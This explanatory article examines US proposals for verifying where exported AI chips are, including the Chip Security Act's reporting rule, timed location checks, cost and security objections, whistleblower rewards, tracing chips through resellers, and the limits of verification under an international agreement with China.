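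The bill's most useful provision may be its reporting rule. If a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, companies would have to inform BIS after allowing a reasonable time for repairs. BIS could then ask about a chip that was not responding without needing evidence that it was in China. However, the bill permits but does not require Commerce to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. Rehman thinks the record should be mandatory. Without it, BIS would have no independent list of the chips that should be responding. Grunewald and Fist argue that BIS could use its existing powers to demand notice of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership.

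As of 5 December 2026, the Chip Security Act is not law. The House approved its annual defense bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026), and negotiators have since been working on a final text with the Senate. Faisal reports that leaders of both chambers had agreed to add the Act and two other chip bills, and that on 3 December Tim Scott gave the last approval they needed. The final text is due within days. The prospects look good because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, but Nvidia successfully lobbied last year to keep another chip measure out of that year's bill.

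The AI Overwatch Act, which contains the ban on Blackwell sales to China, also covers Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad and would give Congress 30 days to block certain export licences. The MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment, would give allied countries 150 days to align their controls with American ones. This could shorten the delays that let Chinese factories stock up on Japanese and Dutch equipment.

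### Cost, security and lost sales

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's own staff told him otherwise, and recalls their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia never put that in writing and didn't comment on his account, but its decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible.

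IAPS estimated that a timing system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, about the price of four of the servers in Greg Lui's alleged order. That doesn't include paying people to follow up on chips that don't respond, which would probably cost much more.

Honest customers would bear some of the burden. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, complained that customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance under the November licence rule. But he said his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval. IAPS similarly argues that governments could rely less on country-wide restrictions if individual buyers could prove where their chips were.

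The security objection is more serious. Nvidia has said that its chips should have "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in the H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that there were any. In *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page for the bill, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the bill's text rules out reading it as requiring kill switches or chips that stop working outside a permitted area. It adds that companies, not the government, would do the checking, and that data centers cut off from the internet could use audits instead.

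These responses answer most of the objection. A timed reply reveals a chip's identity and rough distance, but not what it is computing. Still, any firmware that responds to outside servers gives attackers something new to probe, and a Chinese regulator has little reason to trust an assurance in an American statute. Nvidia has made Fleet Intelligence open source, so outsiders can look for flaws. The drawback of ruling out a kill switch is that a smuggled chip will keep working however many checks it fails.

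Some buyers might avoid chips with location checks, but they would have trouble finding enough alternatives while Huawei's output is so much smaller than Nvidia's. This shortage protects Nvidia's sales, but it will ease if Chinese production grows as fast as some analysts expect.

### People who know

A large diversion involves many people who could report it, such as the person who leases the warehouse, the workers who repack the servers, and the accounts staff who notice who is paying. The Singapore fraud case began with an anonymous tip.

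Grunewald and Fist want Congress to pay for such tips, as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does for financial crimes. The SEC gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. It has paid out more than $2.2 billion since 2011, which implies that it collected $7 billion to $22 billion in those cases. On the same terms, someone who had exposed the exports behind Applied Materials' $252 million fine could have received $25 million to $76 million. In April 2025, senators from both parties proposed a programme to reward tips about chip smuggling. Grunewald and Fist would also let private citizens sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty.

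Rewards paid from fines work best against companies with money. A shell company may have nothing left by the time a court fines it, so a warehouse worker in Malaysia who informs on one could take a serious risk and receive nothing. A fixed payment for each diverted server that investigators recover would suit those cases better.

Interviewing staff is also a good way for inspectors to check whether a data center has been staged. If a site with 5,000 chips loses about 1,000 network links a year, it should have replaced some 500 in six months. Technicians who had worked there during that time would remember many of those repairs and have the paperwork. A crew that had set up the machines three weeks earlier would find it hard to invent a consistent history in separate interviews.

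Investigators can also gather evidence where the chips end up, from the businesses that resell and repair them. Gigabyte traced the Shanghai rack from serial numbers alone, and investigators could get more serial numbers from photographs in advertisements, from repair shops or by buying chips from dealers. Buying 100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $3 million.

Those 100 chips could also help estimate the detection rate, which is a guess in the estimates of smuggling. If 25 of them traced back to buyers in known cases, the rate would be around 25%. If only five did, much more smuggling would be going undetected. The chips would have to come from many dealers, since one dealer's stock might all come from a single diversion.

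### When a state does the hiding

Under an agreement on AI, inspectors might be able to enter declared sites in China, but the Chinese government could warn the sites, delay the visit and choose which technicians the inspectors met, so short notice would be as important as access. Visits to suspect sites would be more valuable than visits to declared ones, though inspectors would need a reason to suspect a particular building.

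Timed location checks would be much less useful under an agreement than under export controls. Under export controls, the aim is to show that a chip in Malaysia is not in China, 2,000 kilometres away. Under an agreement, inspectors would need to tell whether a chip was in its declared building or in a bunker 15 kilometres away. Voltgrid News cites a Georgetown University estimate that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, so a chip in either place could pass. A server inside the declared building would help only if the chip signed its replies extremely quickly.

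IAPS puts treaty verification among the hardest uses of the technology, where the opponent is a state that has large resources and may not care about being caught. It argues that even imperfect checks would raise the state's costs and occasionally catch a mistake. That is true of chips the state has declared and then moved, but it could leave an undeclared chip disconnected and avoid having to fake a reply. Inspectors who had the suppliers' serial numbers would still know which chips weren't replying, and could demand to see each one or its certificate of destruction.

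Secret keys would be less trustworthy in Chinese-made chips, because Huawei would install the keys and could keep copies. A fingerprint like the one Tee and Happel propose would suit these chips better, if it works at scale, because inspectors could record it themselves on their first visit. Neither method would reveal a chip that the factory never reported. Shipment trackers would also help little, because no foreigner would handle a chip going from a Chinese factory to a Chinese army base.

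Informants are the most promising remaining source of information on undeclared chips. Suppose a state has 100 hidden sites with 20 staff each, and each person has a one-in-1,000 chance every year of telling a foreign government. The chance that at least one person does so within a year is 86%. If secrecy laws and surveillance cut each person's chance to one in 10,000, the one-year chance of a leak falls to 18%, and the five-year chance is 63%. These probabilities are invented, but they show how strongly the chance of a leak depends on the state's ability to frighten or vet its staff.

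An informant can also come forward very late. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's secret nuclear plant, gave photographs of it to a British newspaper in 1986, more than 20 years after its reactor started running. Israel then imprisoned him for 18 years. An agreement could offer informants asylum and money, but the state might still be able to punish their families. Inspectors would also have to tell real informants from people sent to mislead them, so they would want a serial number, a photograph or an address they could check.

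Few hidden chips would reach resale or repair shops, but a single chip can be worth more than a technician's yearly pay, so someone may steal one and sell it. If it turned up at a dealer with a serial number that no country had declared, inspectors would have physical evidence of a hidden stock and perhaps a seller who could lead them to it.
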